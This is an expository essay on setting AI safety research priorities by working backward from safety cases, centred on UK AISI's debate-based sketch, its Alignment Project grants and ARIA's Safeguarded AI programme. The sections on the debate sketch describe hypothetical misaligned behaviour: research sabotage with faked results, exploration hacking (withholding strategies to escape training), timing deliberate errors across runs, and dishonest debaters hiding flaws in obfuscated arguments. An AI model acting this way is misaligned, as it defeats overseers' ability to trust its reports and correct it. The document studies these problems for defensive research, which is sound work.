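# Setting AI Safety Research Priorities by Working Backward from the Claims a Safety Argument Needs

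## Safety arguments and the main ways of choosing research

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, mistakes by the systems, or systems acting against the intentions of the people who run them. The field has far more open problems than researchers. Setting priorities means deciding which problems get money, people and computing time now.

The person choosing what research to support is usually a funder with a fixed budget or the leader of a small team, and they have dozens of options. The specialists surveyed for *Expert Survey* (2025) first had to pick from broad categories of research, and the theory category alone included formal verification, decision theory and control theory. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a fund of over £15 million called the Alignment Project, which it has aimed at areas it thinks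 the AI safety community underrates. But to call an area underrated, a funder needs a way to judge how much attention it deserves.

One way to choose AI safety research is to write down the argument a developer would have to make before releasing a powerful system, look for the parts nobody can yet support, and fund work on those. The document containing this argument is called a safety case, an idea borrowed from older branches of engineering.

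### What a safety case contains

The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The Ministry's online safety guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), repeats this wording from a defence standard. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965. Aviation, rail, offshore oil and medicine came later.

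*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the simple example of an insulin pump. The top claim, which is the statement the safety case sets out to establish, is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Nobody could tell whether this claim was true without knowing what its terms mean, so Hawkins defines them. "The pump" is the device in a particular design document, "routine use" is whatever the user's guide describes, and "adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced every risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

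The top claim depends on lower claims, called premises. The pump's makers keep a log of three known hazards: blood sugar falling too low, blood sugar rising too high, and infection. For each hazard, Hawkins writes a premise that the makers have dealt with it adequately. This way of splitting the top claim is called the decomposition. An engineer could instead have split the claim by component or by stage of the pump's life, which would have produced different premises.

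The evidence is the bottom level of the argument. Hawkins does not detail the evidence for the three hazards, but does so for a further premise, that hospital staff use the pump as intended. That premise is supported by a user manual, training materials, training records and audit reports. Holloway's *Safety Case Notations* gives an example with numbers, for a control system with three hazards. A formal proof shows that the design has eliminated one of them. For the worst of the others, engineers run a fault tree analysis, which combines the failure rates of the parts into a failure rate for the whole. The resulting rate is below one occurrence in a million years, the example's limit for a catastrophe.

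A gap is a premise that still lacks adequate evidence or a working method. The safety argument for the pump has gaps too, because training records and audit reports cannot exist until hospitals start using it, but everyone knows how to keep training records. Many of the gaps in an argument about advanced AI are harder to fill because nobody knows what the evidence would look like.

### Why the AI version is still a sketch

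The top claim is easy to write. As an illustration, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets the bar at less than one chance in ten million per year that a model causes an event killing a thousand people or more. Observation alone cannot establish such a low rate. By a common rule of thumb, *n* years without an accident support a yearly rate below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so this claim would take some thirty million accident-free years. Engineers address the same problem with fault trees, which calculate a system's failure rate from the measured failure rates of parts such as valves and relays, but a neural network has no comparable parts.

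For weaker models, developers can instead argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it or its user tried. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument in *Safety Cases*. In *Safety cases at AISI*, which set out its plans as of 2024, UK AISI held that capability tests were enough to rule out the most severe risks, such as irreversible loss of control, for the models of that time. The argument stops working once a model is capable of causing the catastrophe.

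The remaining arguments are harder to support. A developer can argue that monitoring and restrictions would stop a dangerous model from doing harm, that the model could do harm but reliably won't, or that trustworthy AI advisers have vouched for it. Clymer and colleagues graded sixteen arguments, including inability arguments, on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give at best, and how well they would carry over to very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. The grades are their own judgments from March 2024, and methods have advanced since, but later work does not suggest that the problem has gone away. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build their argument on a training method in which AI systems debate each other, and they say that it cannot yet support a strong case. As late as August 2026, Barrett,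 Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found that developers of the most capable models were not giving customers safety cases for those models. The reason may be commercial caution as much as missing science.

Researchers also disagree about what the argument has to cover. The open disputes UK AISI lists include whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to contain them, and whether people can keep supervising systems that outperform them. A developer writing a full safety case today would have to assume the results of experiments that nobody has run.

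Researchers write safety case sketches, which are draft safety cases for systems that do not yet exist, with some premises assumed or left without evidence. UK AISI wants its sketches to be detailed even where the details have to be guessed, because it thinks readers can check a specific argument for flaws more easily than a general one. However, a sketch built on guesses about one system may not fit the next.

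### Working backward from the claim

Researchers can turn a sketch of a safety argument into a research plan by starting at the top and identifying what work would supply evidence for each premise that lacks it. This is called backward chaining, which means starting from a goal and repeatedly asking what must be true or done first, until one reaches something that people can work on now. The procedure comes from early AI. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s, worked toward a goal by setting subgoals. MYCIN, a medical expert system from Stanford in the 1970s, started with the question of which bacterium was causing an infection, then worked back to the rules that could answer it and to the findings those rules required from the doctor.

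One example for AI is an inability argument, whose top claim is that a model cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Clymer and colleagues list what must hold to support this claim. A red team (testers who play the attacker) must have worked out how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe, and designed test tasks that a model would have to master before it could carry out those plans. The model must fail these tasks even after developers train it to succeed at them. The red team must also be roughly as good at finding dangerous plans as the model's real users will be.

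Clymer and colleagues think that last premise looks weak, because users may combine the model with other software ("scaffolding") that the testers never tried. So one asks again what would make the premise believable. It would be enough that better scaffolding adds little, or that somebody would notice in time when it adds a lot. A small team could begin studying this question this month by running the same test tasks with each new generation of scaffolding and recording how far the scores rise.

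Defence engineers have planned in much this way for years. In ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the Ministry tells new projects to draw the tree of claims early, use it to identify the evidence they will need, and replace assumptions with evidence as testing proceeds. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI authors have mostly neglected this kind of planning and treat the safety case as a justification for release, assembled after the system exists. Choosing research from a sketch, years before any release, seems closer to what they want. Defence engineers, however, are mostly scheduling analyses and tests they already know how to perform, whereas a gap in an AI sketch may be an unsolved scientific problem with no guarantee of a solution.

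Backward chaining needs a goal that can be stated precisely and a decomposition that leaves out nothing important. The decomposition goes wrong more often. According to the Ministry's guidance, reviewers find it harder to identify what an argument omits than to check what it contains. The RAF Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry concluded that the safety case had "missed the key dangers". Feakins and colleagues point to a subtler omission in a published AI example, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. One missing premise is presumably that the tests would have revealed the danger if it were there. Someone checking the diagram for gaps would miss this omission because no box is empty.

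Another risk is confirmation bias, which Hawkins counts among the standard complaints about safety cases. People who begin from the conclusion that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports it. To counter this, Hawkins would have developers write down challenges to their argument at each level before going on to the next. Safety cases are widely used, but it is uncertain whether they make systems safer. The 2024 review by Buhl, Sett and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way, although most practitioners consider them effective.

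### Other ways to choose

Curiosity-driven research starts from a puzzling phenomenon, or from a technique that has just begun to work, without fixing a use for the results beforehand. It requires the least foreknowledge about applications, but it needs researchers with good judgment about which puzzles are tractable and a funder willing to trust them. UK AISI argues in its 2025 research agenda that when people cannot tell which problems are most critical, they tend to choose those that are theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on, and neglect the rest. This is the institute's diagnosis, and it does not count projects to support it.

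The ITN method ranks an existing list of problems by importance (how much a solution would matter), tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness (how few people already work on the problem). Usually someone scores each problem on the three criteria and combines the scores. For basic research, the tractability score can be little more than a guess. The method also misses any problem that isn't on the list. It combines easily with other methods. For example, UK AISI works backward from safety cases, but it also judges neglectedness when it steers its fund towards underrated areas.

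Backcasting begins with a description of a desired future, such as a country that no longer burns fossil fuels, and works back to the steps that would lead there. It closely resembles backward chaining from a safety case, but it usually ends in a sequence of policies and investments, whereas a safety case ends in evidence for a claim. Its users must agree that they want the future they describe, even if they don't believe it is likely, and must describe it in enough detail to tell which steps lead towards it.

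A technology roadmap is a plan, usually shared by an industry, that sets dates for performance targets and lists the problems still to be solved for each one. The best-known example is from semiconductor manufacturing. Planners start from the next target on a trend, so they need a measure of progress that everyone accepts and a trend steady enough to predict dates. Chipmakers could measure the size of a transistor, but AI safety has no comparable measure, which is probably the main obstacle to making a similar roadmap.

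### Questions for comparing cases

Each of these methods sounds reasonable in the abstract, so a comparison has to come from what happened when people used them. For each case, the questions are where the list of problems came from, what it caught, what it missed, and how people corrected it.

The insulin pump argument took its hazards from a hazard log, which listed three but missed allergic reactions to the pump's materials. Experience with earlier infusion pumps revealed that hazard. Hawkins corrects the argument by adding the hazard to the log, writing a fourth premise, and requiring a procedure for users to report any further hazards. This correction depended on patients having already used similar devices. Nobody wants to discover a missing premise about a catastrophic AI risk that way, so it matters a good deal whether a method includes a way to find omissions earlier.

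## The UK AI Security Institute's list of problems from a debate safety case

The fullest example of this method comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Its staff sketched a safety case for an AI system that does research, published a list of the problems that had to be solved to complete the case, and then ran a fund that awarded £27 million to outside teams.

### From sketches to an agenda

In August 2024 the institute announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any existing ones, concentrating on systems that act on their own and might escape human control. It wanted to start long before anyone could write a full safety case, so that a record of the missing evidence could guide research while there was still time to do it. The institute warned that its first sketches would not give high confidence. Because nobody knew whether AI progress would level off before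 the severe risks became possible, it thought it made sense to prepare for both outcomes rather than wait.

By the following spring, the institute was using the sketches to organise other people's work. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) starts from the claim that a model is safe to use on some range of problems and splits it into the subclaims that must hold. It keeps splitting those subclaims until it reaches research problems that can be stated as a theorem to prove or a test to run. The institute's alignment team, which included Pfau, would then fund as many separate attempts at each problem as it could.

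According to the agenda that UK AISI published in May 2025, researchers drift toward appealing or easy problems because it is hard to see which problems depend on which others. A theorist may prove that some training method produces honest systems, but the proof is of little use unless engineers can run the method at a reasonable cost and experiments show that real models behave as the theory predicts. The value of each piece of research depends on what other people are doing, which is hard to follow from inside one specialty.

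The institute also expected many of the gaps to be well-defined problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science. Specialists could work on them in parallel without understanding the whole argument, and the team thought that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as alignment then had. This approach depends heavily on the sketch, because a complexity theorist working on one listed problem has no particular reason to notice that another is missing.

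### The system and the claim about it

Buhl and colleagues built their sketch around debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. One AI system answers a question, a second criticizes the answer, and a judge picks the winner, which training then rewards. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a computer program. The critic says that a certain function returns the wrong value. The system that wrote the code traces the function step by step, the critic disputes one step, and the argument narrows to which version of a library the program uses, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

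The sketch describes a hypothetical AI system that is somewhat better than people at AI research. An AI company uses it internally, in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send in a research question. The system works for perhaps twelve hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the system gives advice but cannot run code. It would need a similar safety case of its own, which Buhl and colleagues leave for later. They focus on the danger of sabotage, such as a paper with faked results that misleads the company's safety researchers.

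UK AISI's top claim is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting, which they support by arguing that the system is honest. They chose honesty because many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm involve deceiving people. An honest system could also tell its users whether a proposed plan was dangerous, and honesty is easier to define than most things people want from AI. The sketch defines honesty crudely, as giving correct answers. This requires more than honesty, since an honest person can be mistaken, and the agenda lists a better definition among its open problems.

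The argument has four main premises:

- The debate game rewards correct answers, provided that both sides play it well.
- Training has in fact taught the systems to play it well.
- The system's behaviour stays similar once people start using it.
- In this setting, it is enough for the system to be right most of the time.

The top two premises rely on what the institute calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process will produce a system with some desired property if it has enough resources, such as training time, good data and a large enough network. The proof has to come with evidence that the real process had enough. Pfau presents this as a middle course between testing current models, which cannot cover every case in advance, and proving that one particular model never misbehaves on any input, which seems very hard.

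### Whether the game rewards correct answers

A debate that followed up every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge ruling on each branch, would take far too long to run. A real debate follows only one path through this tree, but if both players are strong, they will steer toward the points that matter, so the winner on that path would probably have won the exhaustive debate too. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good. The premise therefore requires both that the real debate give nearly the same answers as the exhaustive one and that the exhaustive one give true answers.

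Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the former. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast that they came to light at OpenAI, when Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop them, but one strategy still worked. The dishonest debater would build a long, plausible argument with a flaw that neither side could find. The honest debater could only say that something was wrong somewhere, and the dishonest debater would reply that anyone who knew of a flaw could point to it.

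Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a mathematical version, in which two debaters consider a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime. The dishonest one says it is prime anyway, divides all the smaller numbers into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which. RSA encryption depends on that being infeasible.

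Prover-estimator debate changes what the honest side has to do. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, says how likely each one is to be true. He does not have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and at the end a human judges a claim small enough to check. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error if she got the direction right, and loses the same amount if she got it wrong. In each earlier round, she earns a similar reward for catching Bob in an inconsistency.

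To see why this helps, suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a one-in-ten chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth and she earns very little. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about a hundredth. Alice cannot win this way because she has hidden the flaw from herself as well as from Bob.

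The main theorem turns this into a gap in rewards. Let *d* be the number of rounds and ρ a measure of how fragile the argument is. An honest Alice who can answer all her own subclaims can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If she sometimes lies, Bob can limit her expected reward to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. Alice therefore does best by answering honestly. Bob needs more computing power than Alice to do this, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is only practical when Alice splits her claims into few parts.

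The theorem also assumes stability, which ρ measures. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε. Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would take serious flaws in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. So in the worst case, a 1/4 chance of error in each favourable study can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, and ρ is 4. A conclusion that needs every one of a hundred steps to hold has a ρ of 100.

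The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Many mathematical proofs are unstable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving those to proof-checking software and keeping debate for messier evidence. Rejecting correct arguments makes debate less useful without making it less safe, though a developer whose system kept rejecting good research would be under pressure to use something else.

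A perfect shortcut to the exhaustive debate would not help if the exhaustive debate gave false answers, and Buhl and colleagues describe several ways it could. Some true claims may have no step-by-step defence, possibly including a good researcher's judgement about which project is promising. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last small question would miss the switch. Older versions of debate could punish this inconsistency through cross-examination, but prover-estimator debate cannot.

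Human judges are a further problem. Their random mistakes should average out over many debates, but their systematic errors do not. If people reliably fall for a certain kind of argument, training will reward the systems for using it. Buhl and colleagues would test judges on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but admit that the results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. The sketch also replaces most human judging with an AI model that imitates the judges, so someone has to show that the model imitates them accurately.

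In a reply to a comment on UK AISI's agenda, Irving suggested requiring less of the judges by assuming only that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. The protocol would then check whether errors on that fraction of questions could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they could. As he says, this is still a big assumption about people.

### Whether training taught the systems to play well

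The theorem is about best play, so its guarantee holds only for debaters near an equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The obvious sign that training has reached this point is that rewards have stopped rising, but this also happens when training gets stuck in a mediocre strategy or the system is holding back.

Holding back in this way is called exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a system tries, so a system that avoids certain strategies can prevent training from reinforcing them. For example, a debater might always withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Its rewards would then level off as if it had nothing left to learn.

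Buhl and colleagues think this is the most likely way for the premise to fail, but they call that view "mostly a hunch" and leave the box for its evidence blank. They want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the system has not passed up much reward. One idea is to have a model they already trust attempt a task many times and keep the best attempt, to estimate what a system could achieve without holding back. Another is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. None of these ideas yet gives a robust guarantee, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap.

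Stating the problem in terms of missed reward helps because missed reward is at least a quantity, whereas "scheming" is hard to define, let alone measure. The same precision helps with a related problem that the institute calls eliciting bad contexts, which means finding situations in which a model that seems well behaved would act differently. UK AISI points out that researchers who study the insides of neural networks could look for such situations without decoding the whole network. People who design debate protocols could assume that the search will succeed and work on the protocols in the meantime.

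### Deployment and the cost of a few mistakes

A system may behave differently after deployment than it did in training, because the questions are new or because it behaved well only while it was being trained. The sketch addresses this by continuing the training during deployment. Debates continue about every answer and action, and the developer updates the system at short intervals with the same rewards as before. As an extra check, a version of the system trained to check papers debates the finished paper several times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every time.

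Most of the evidence for this premise would concern engineering, such as whether updates come often enough. Each correction arrives after the mistake, so continued training is no protection if a single wrong action could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues accept that this probably rules out the argument for the most dangerous systems. They hope it could still cover an early system doing alignment research under careful conditions, and that research might help with the harder cases.

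The remaining claim is that being right most of the time is enough. Buhl and colleagues suppose that successful sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, and propose calculating whether the system could commit that many at its error rate. The calculation is simple if errors are random. Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions per run and gets one in a thousand wrong, so it averages ten errors per run, and sabotage takes fifty. The chance of fifty random errors in one run is far below one in a trillion. But a system that could choose when to make errors might make none in four runs and fifty in the fifth, and still average ten.

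Because of this danger, Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if a capable enemy had chosen it, and the resets between runs are meant to stop the system from coordinating with its later selves. An average error rate is still a weak basis for a claim about the worst run. The agenda notes the general difficulty that learning theory treats failures as random, while an advanced model might control when they happen.

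A system could also commit sabotage without making any errors. An open-ended request usually has many good answers, and the system could keep choosing ones that leave openings for a later attack. Pfau gives the example of a system that steers researchers away from a promising direction with answers that each look reasonable and might win their debates. The institute therefore wants a method of "unexploitable search", which would pick among good answers with enough randomness that no hidden aim could guide the choice.

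### Progress on the list

The May 2025 agenda lists seven empirical and seven theoretical problems from the debate work, with a warning that many were not yet concrete enough to work on. The most visible progress since then has been on the debate protocol, which was not yet published when Buhl and colleagues relied on it.

The paper appeared in June 2025 with an error in its main theorem. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is wrong given what is true of the others) when it should have used each subclaim's own chance of being wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, complexity theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the corrected version with them as co-authors in July 2026. This is good evidence for the institute's belief that outside specialists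 can contribute once someone has stated a problem precisely. It is weaker evidence for the institute's way of recruiting them, since Li and Xun acknowledge other funders.

The corrected paper says only that the protocol mitigates the obfuscated arguments problem, and a few weeks before it came out, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was no good solution. Nobody has shown whether stability is necessary or how many real questions satisfy it. The authors also list systematic human error and hidden information in subclaims as unsolved, and say the full safety case has "a lot more holes to fill".

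One task on the agenda was to build models deliberately trained to show exploration hacking, so that other researchers could test remedies on them. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports such models, but whether the behaviour would arise without deliberate training remains open. Pfau has been mentoring a team at Arcadia Alignment that is testing how well the theory of debate applies to practical alignment tasks. Irving says that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, which limits what researchers can learn from them about the long, branching debates in the theorems.

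As far as these papers show, people did this work rather than AI systems. One reason may be that several items on the institute's list require finding the right definition, of honesty or of a search that nobody can exploit, rather than proving a theorem. Once a definition exists, AI systems may well be able to do the rest. They have become very good at proving theorems, and Resolution, a research organisation that Irving and others founded in 2026, cites their disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Resolution's founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they expect people to keep supplying much of the judgment for now.

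### How much the sketch contributed

UK AISI says that the problems on its list "are not novel to the safety case sketch" and that the sketch clarified what exactly needs solving and which assumptions a researcher may make. The obfuscated arguments problem, for example, emerged from Barnes's experiments, in which people tried a protocol, watched it fail and repaired it. Backward chaining later showed where that failure would break a larger argument.

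The sketch changed some priorities. Irving wrote that the exercise made him think exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than he had supposed, which he found encouraging because exploration hacking might be solvable. Buhl and colleagues say that writing the sketch gave them research ideas and became the basis of the alignment part of the institute's agenda. These are the impressions of people who invented and used the method, but they are still informative, because a planning exercise probably isn't worth doing if it changes nobody's mind.

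A larger limitation is that the institute had chosen debate before it started working backward. Irving had co-invented debate seven years earlier and was helping to design the new protocol, and Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch with that protocol in mind. The claim that a system is safe does not by itself lead to debate. If debate turns out to be the wrong approach, some of the problems on the list would no longer be relevant.

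One commenter on the agenda did not expect debate to work, but was glad that the list included problems that would be useful to solve anyway. The commenter argued that one could arrive at some of the same problems by asking what would make learning from human feedback work, or what would make it safe to train systems that plan with a model of the world. Irving agreed that it was important for some of the resulting ideas not to depend on debate. A month earlier, Pfau had expressed the hope that someone could replace debate with another oversight method and still find the same subproblems.

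This seems right for much of the list. Exploration hacking is a concern for any method that trains a system by rewarding it, and systematic human error is a concern for any method that relies on people. Irving thinks obfuscated arguments threaten every form of scalable oversight. The problems about stability and the details of the protocol are more specific to debate. A funder who doubts debate could therefore use the list selectively, but comparing it with a second sketch built around a different method would be better. Neither Pfau nor the commenter offered one.

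The commenter also thought the list was missing something. It asks researchers to define vague ideas precisely and then apply them, but some ideas may be too big to define in advance. For example, every human error is systematic given a detailed enough account of human psychology. The commenter wanted research on how AI systems could safely learn such ideas. Irving's suggestion about an unknown fraction of wrong answers was partly a reply to this, although it mostly avoids the big idea instead of defining it. Still, an outside reader identified a possible gap within days or weeks of publication, which is much better than discovering it through an accident. Other critics object to more than the list. Feakins and colleagues, for example, argue that AI safety case research is moving away from the engineering practice it borrows from.

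### From the list to the Alignment Project

The institute described its funding plan as a direct continuation of this work. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* sets out a plan to break the alignment problem into parts and then direct money and effort to those parts. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with money from governments, companies and charities.

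AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans, including their theory of change, which explains how the research would lead to its intended outcome. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 grants, funding roughly one application in thirteen. By then, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The average is £450,000 per project, though AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million.

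In its call for proposals, The Alignment Project, the fund gives preference to underrated areas. That preference could not have come from a safety case, because a premise may be essential to the argument and already have plenty of people working on it. The gaps in the sketch were therefore not the fund's only basis for choosing what to pay for.

The call also sorted its questions by academic discipline, so that an economist or a cognitive scientist could go straight to the relevant part. This suits the aim of bringing in outsiders, but it hides the connections between problems that the sketch was supposed to reveal. The scope was wider too, since it included AI control, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned, and applicants could propose work on problems the institute had not listed.

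Many of the alignment questions nevertheless concerned debate and other forms of scalable oversight, and some areas were described in much more detail than others. The institute explained that this mostly reflected what its own teams and collaborators had worked on, and in *Our priority research areas* it asked readers not to take this emphasis as a sign of importance. Applicants may still have favored the more detailed areas, because a well-described problem is easier to write a proposal about. The team's past interests could therefore have shaped the applications even if the reviewers ignored them.

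Reviewers then judged each first-stage application on feasibility, the team's ability, relevance, innovation and how readily others could act on the results. The institute had identified the evidence it needed by working backward, but it still had to choose among the people who applied. Under these criteria, sensible as they are for a funder, a vital premise with no feasible proposal would get no money, which is the kind of neglect the 2025 agenda was meant to correct.

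AISI picked out three projects to show the range of its portfolio, so they are weak evidence of the balance among the other 57. One, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, studies a training method whose outcome is easier to predict. This seems close to the sketch's question of where training ends up. In another, LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This has something in common with debate but is a separate approach to safety. The third applies the economics of incentives and information to AI, including the question of what a system should remember or forget, and does not obviously fill any gap in the debate argument.

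The government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. In a later notice, AISI said that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. AISI did not explain why in the notice, or say what will happen to problems that attracted no good proposal in the first round. It is too early to judge whether the 60 projects filled the gaps they were meant to fill.

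Several of the people behind the agenda had meanwhile changed their approach. Irving and Pfau left the institute to help start Resolution, which was announced in June 2026 and has since received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Irving had spent most of his early time at the institute on safety cases. In *Reflections on AISI*, he describes "broadening out" from them and says no single approach to alignment is very likely to work. Resolution therefore plans to pursue several at once, including scalable oversight, learning theory and the study of the personalities that models acquire in training.

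Resolution's founders still reason backward in places. They note that debate is useless if its safe equilibria exist in theory but practical training cannot reach them, and they want learning theorists to find out whether training can, which is the second premise of the 2025 sketch. But the work on learning theory no longer depends on debate for its justification, because Resolution would fund it anyway.

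## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and its change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British government body, began with a much more demanding claim than honesty. It has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that an AI system acting in the physical world, for example by balancing an electricity grid, could have a mathematically checked limit on the harm it might do. In early 2024 he worked backward from that claim to the components it would need, and ARIA divided the work and the money accordingly. About two years later, ARIA had cancelled one of the three main areas of work and redirected another.

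### What the guarantee needs

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, begins with the familiar complaint that tests cover only a finite set of questions, while users ask others. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that, for every starting condition in an infinite family, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most some number *p*.

A claim about events has to cover the AI system's surroundings as well as its inputs and outputs. For example, whether it is safe to open a switch depends on what is connected to it. The guarantee therefore requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of the surroundings and how they change. People have to audit this model, because the guarantee is worthless if the model leaves out something that matters.

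It also needs a specification of what counts as acceptable. In Dalrymple's example, the AI system must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This excludes harm that would have happened anyway, so if an electricity grid would fail under an idle controller, a controller could black out the hospitals that would have lost power anyway and still meet the specification. A real specification for a grid would need a better baseline, and mathematics alone cannot determine which baseline to use.

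A proof certificate comes next. It is extra information supplied with an answer to make the answer easy to check. One kind, the barrier certificate, is a function that assigns a non-negative number to every possible state of the system. The number must be at least 1 in every unsafe state and at most 0.0001 in every permitted starting state, and on average it must never rise as the system runs. For the system to reach an unsafe state, the number would have to grow at least ten-thousandfold. A non-negative number that never rises on average has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of growing that much, so the certificate proves the bound for all the starting states at once.

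Finding such a function may take an enormous search, but checking one is usually much easier. The last component is therefore a checker, a program simple enough for people to verify. If the checker is sound, a developer can let a powerful AI system search for the certificate without trusting that system, because a false proof would fail the check.

Dalrymple calls the whole arrangement a gatekeeper because it lets an AI system act only within agreed limits. In one version, a verifier checks each action just before the system takes it, to confirm that a backup controller could still restore safety afterward. If the verifier cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over. Dalrymple's revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024) also allowed asymptotic guarantees, the weaker alternative to proof that UK AISI's debate sketch relies on.

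### From components to budgets

Dalrymple grouped the work into three areas, each of which had to overcome an objection. His thesis gave no funding amounts, but ARIA published most of them in three calls for proposals that share the programme's title. These covered applications (August 2024), software and interfaces (February 2025), and machine learning (June 2025).

| Area | Objection | Money planned |
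|---|---|---|
| Tooling, at first called scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | £14.2 million for software and interfaces, plus grants for theory and social science |
| Machine learning | Training AI systems to meet such a specification would not be competitive | £18 million |
| Applications | The economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway | £5.4 million for pilots, then a little over £8 million |

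Only the objection about specifications directly concerns whether a guarantee is possible. The other two concern Dalrymple's theory of change, in which a guarantee helps only if people choose guaranteed systems over ordinary ones. So he was working backward from two goals, producing a guarantee and creating demand for guaranteed systems.

The theorists started first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 of their funded projects, which should together produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and certificates. Dalrymple planned to treat the theorists' initial projects as provisional and let them change direction every quarter or even every month.

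The plan for machine learning was much more rigid. ARIA wanted one organisation to do all the work, because a method for making AI systems reliably meet any specification would also work for harmful specifications. The organisation had to be a British non-profit with excellent security and a board bound to serve humanity. Companies and universities could set up an affiliated non-profit but could not do the work themselves. Other teams would depend on the organisation to approve the requirements for the programme's software by May 2026 and to take over maintaining the code in 2027.

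Dalrymple's most ambitious premise was that rival powers might agree to use the most advanced AI only behind gatekeepers. He modelled this as a game in which two players each choose guaranteed or mainstream AI, with payoffs ranging from 0 for an accident that wipes out all value to 1 for the best possible outcome. In his main example, mainstream AI has a 50% chance of ending in such an accident, and guaranteed AI has a 0.6% chance. Guaranteed AI also earns only about 17% as much as mainstream AI for the first ten years.

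If both players choose guaranteed AI, each can expect 0.66. A player who switches to mainstream AI while the other does not can expect 0.51, so neither gains by switching. But if one player goes mainstream, the other can expect only 0.08 by staying with guaranteed AI, compared with 0.28 by going mainstream too. Each player should therefore choose guaranteed AI if it trusts the other to do the same.

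The programme was supposed to make this trust worthwhile. Dalrymple guessed that people in 2024 expected guaranteed AI to need 30 years of research and to produce about 3% of the value of mainstream AI in the meantime. Under those assumptions, joint caution is worth only about 0.23 in his model, so both players would rather race. A convincing demonstration could change those expectations.

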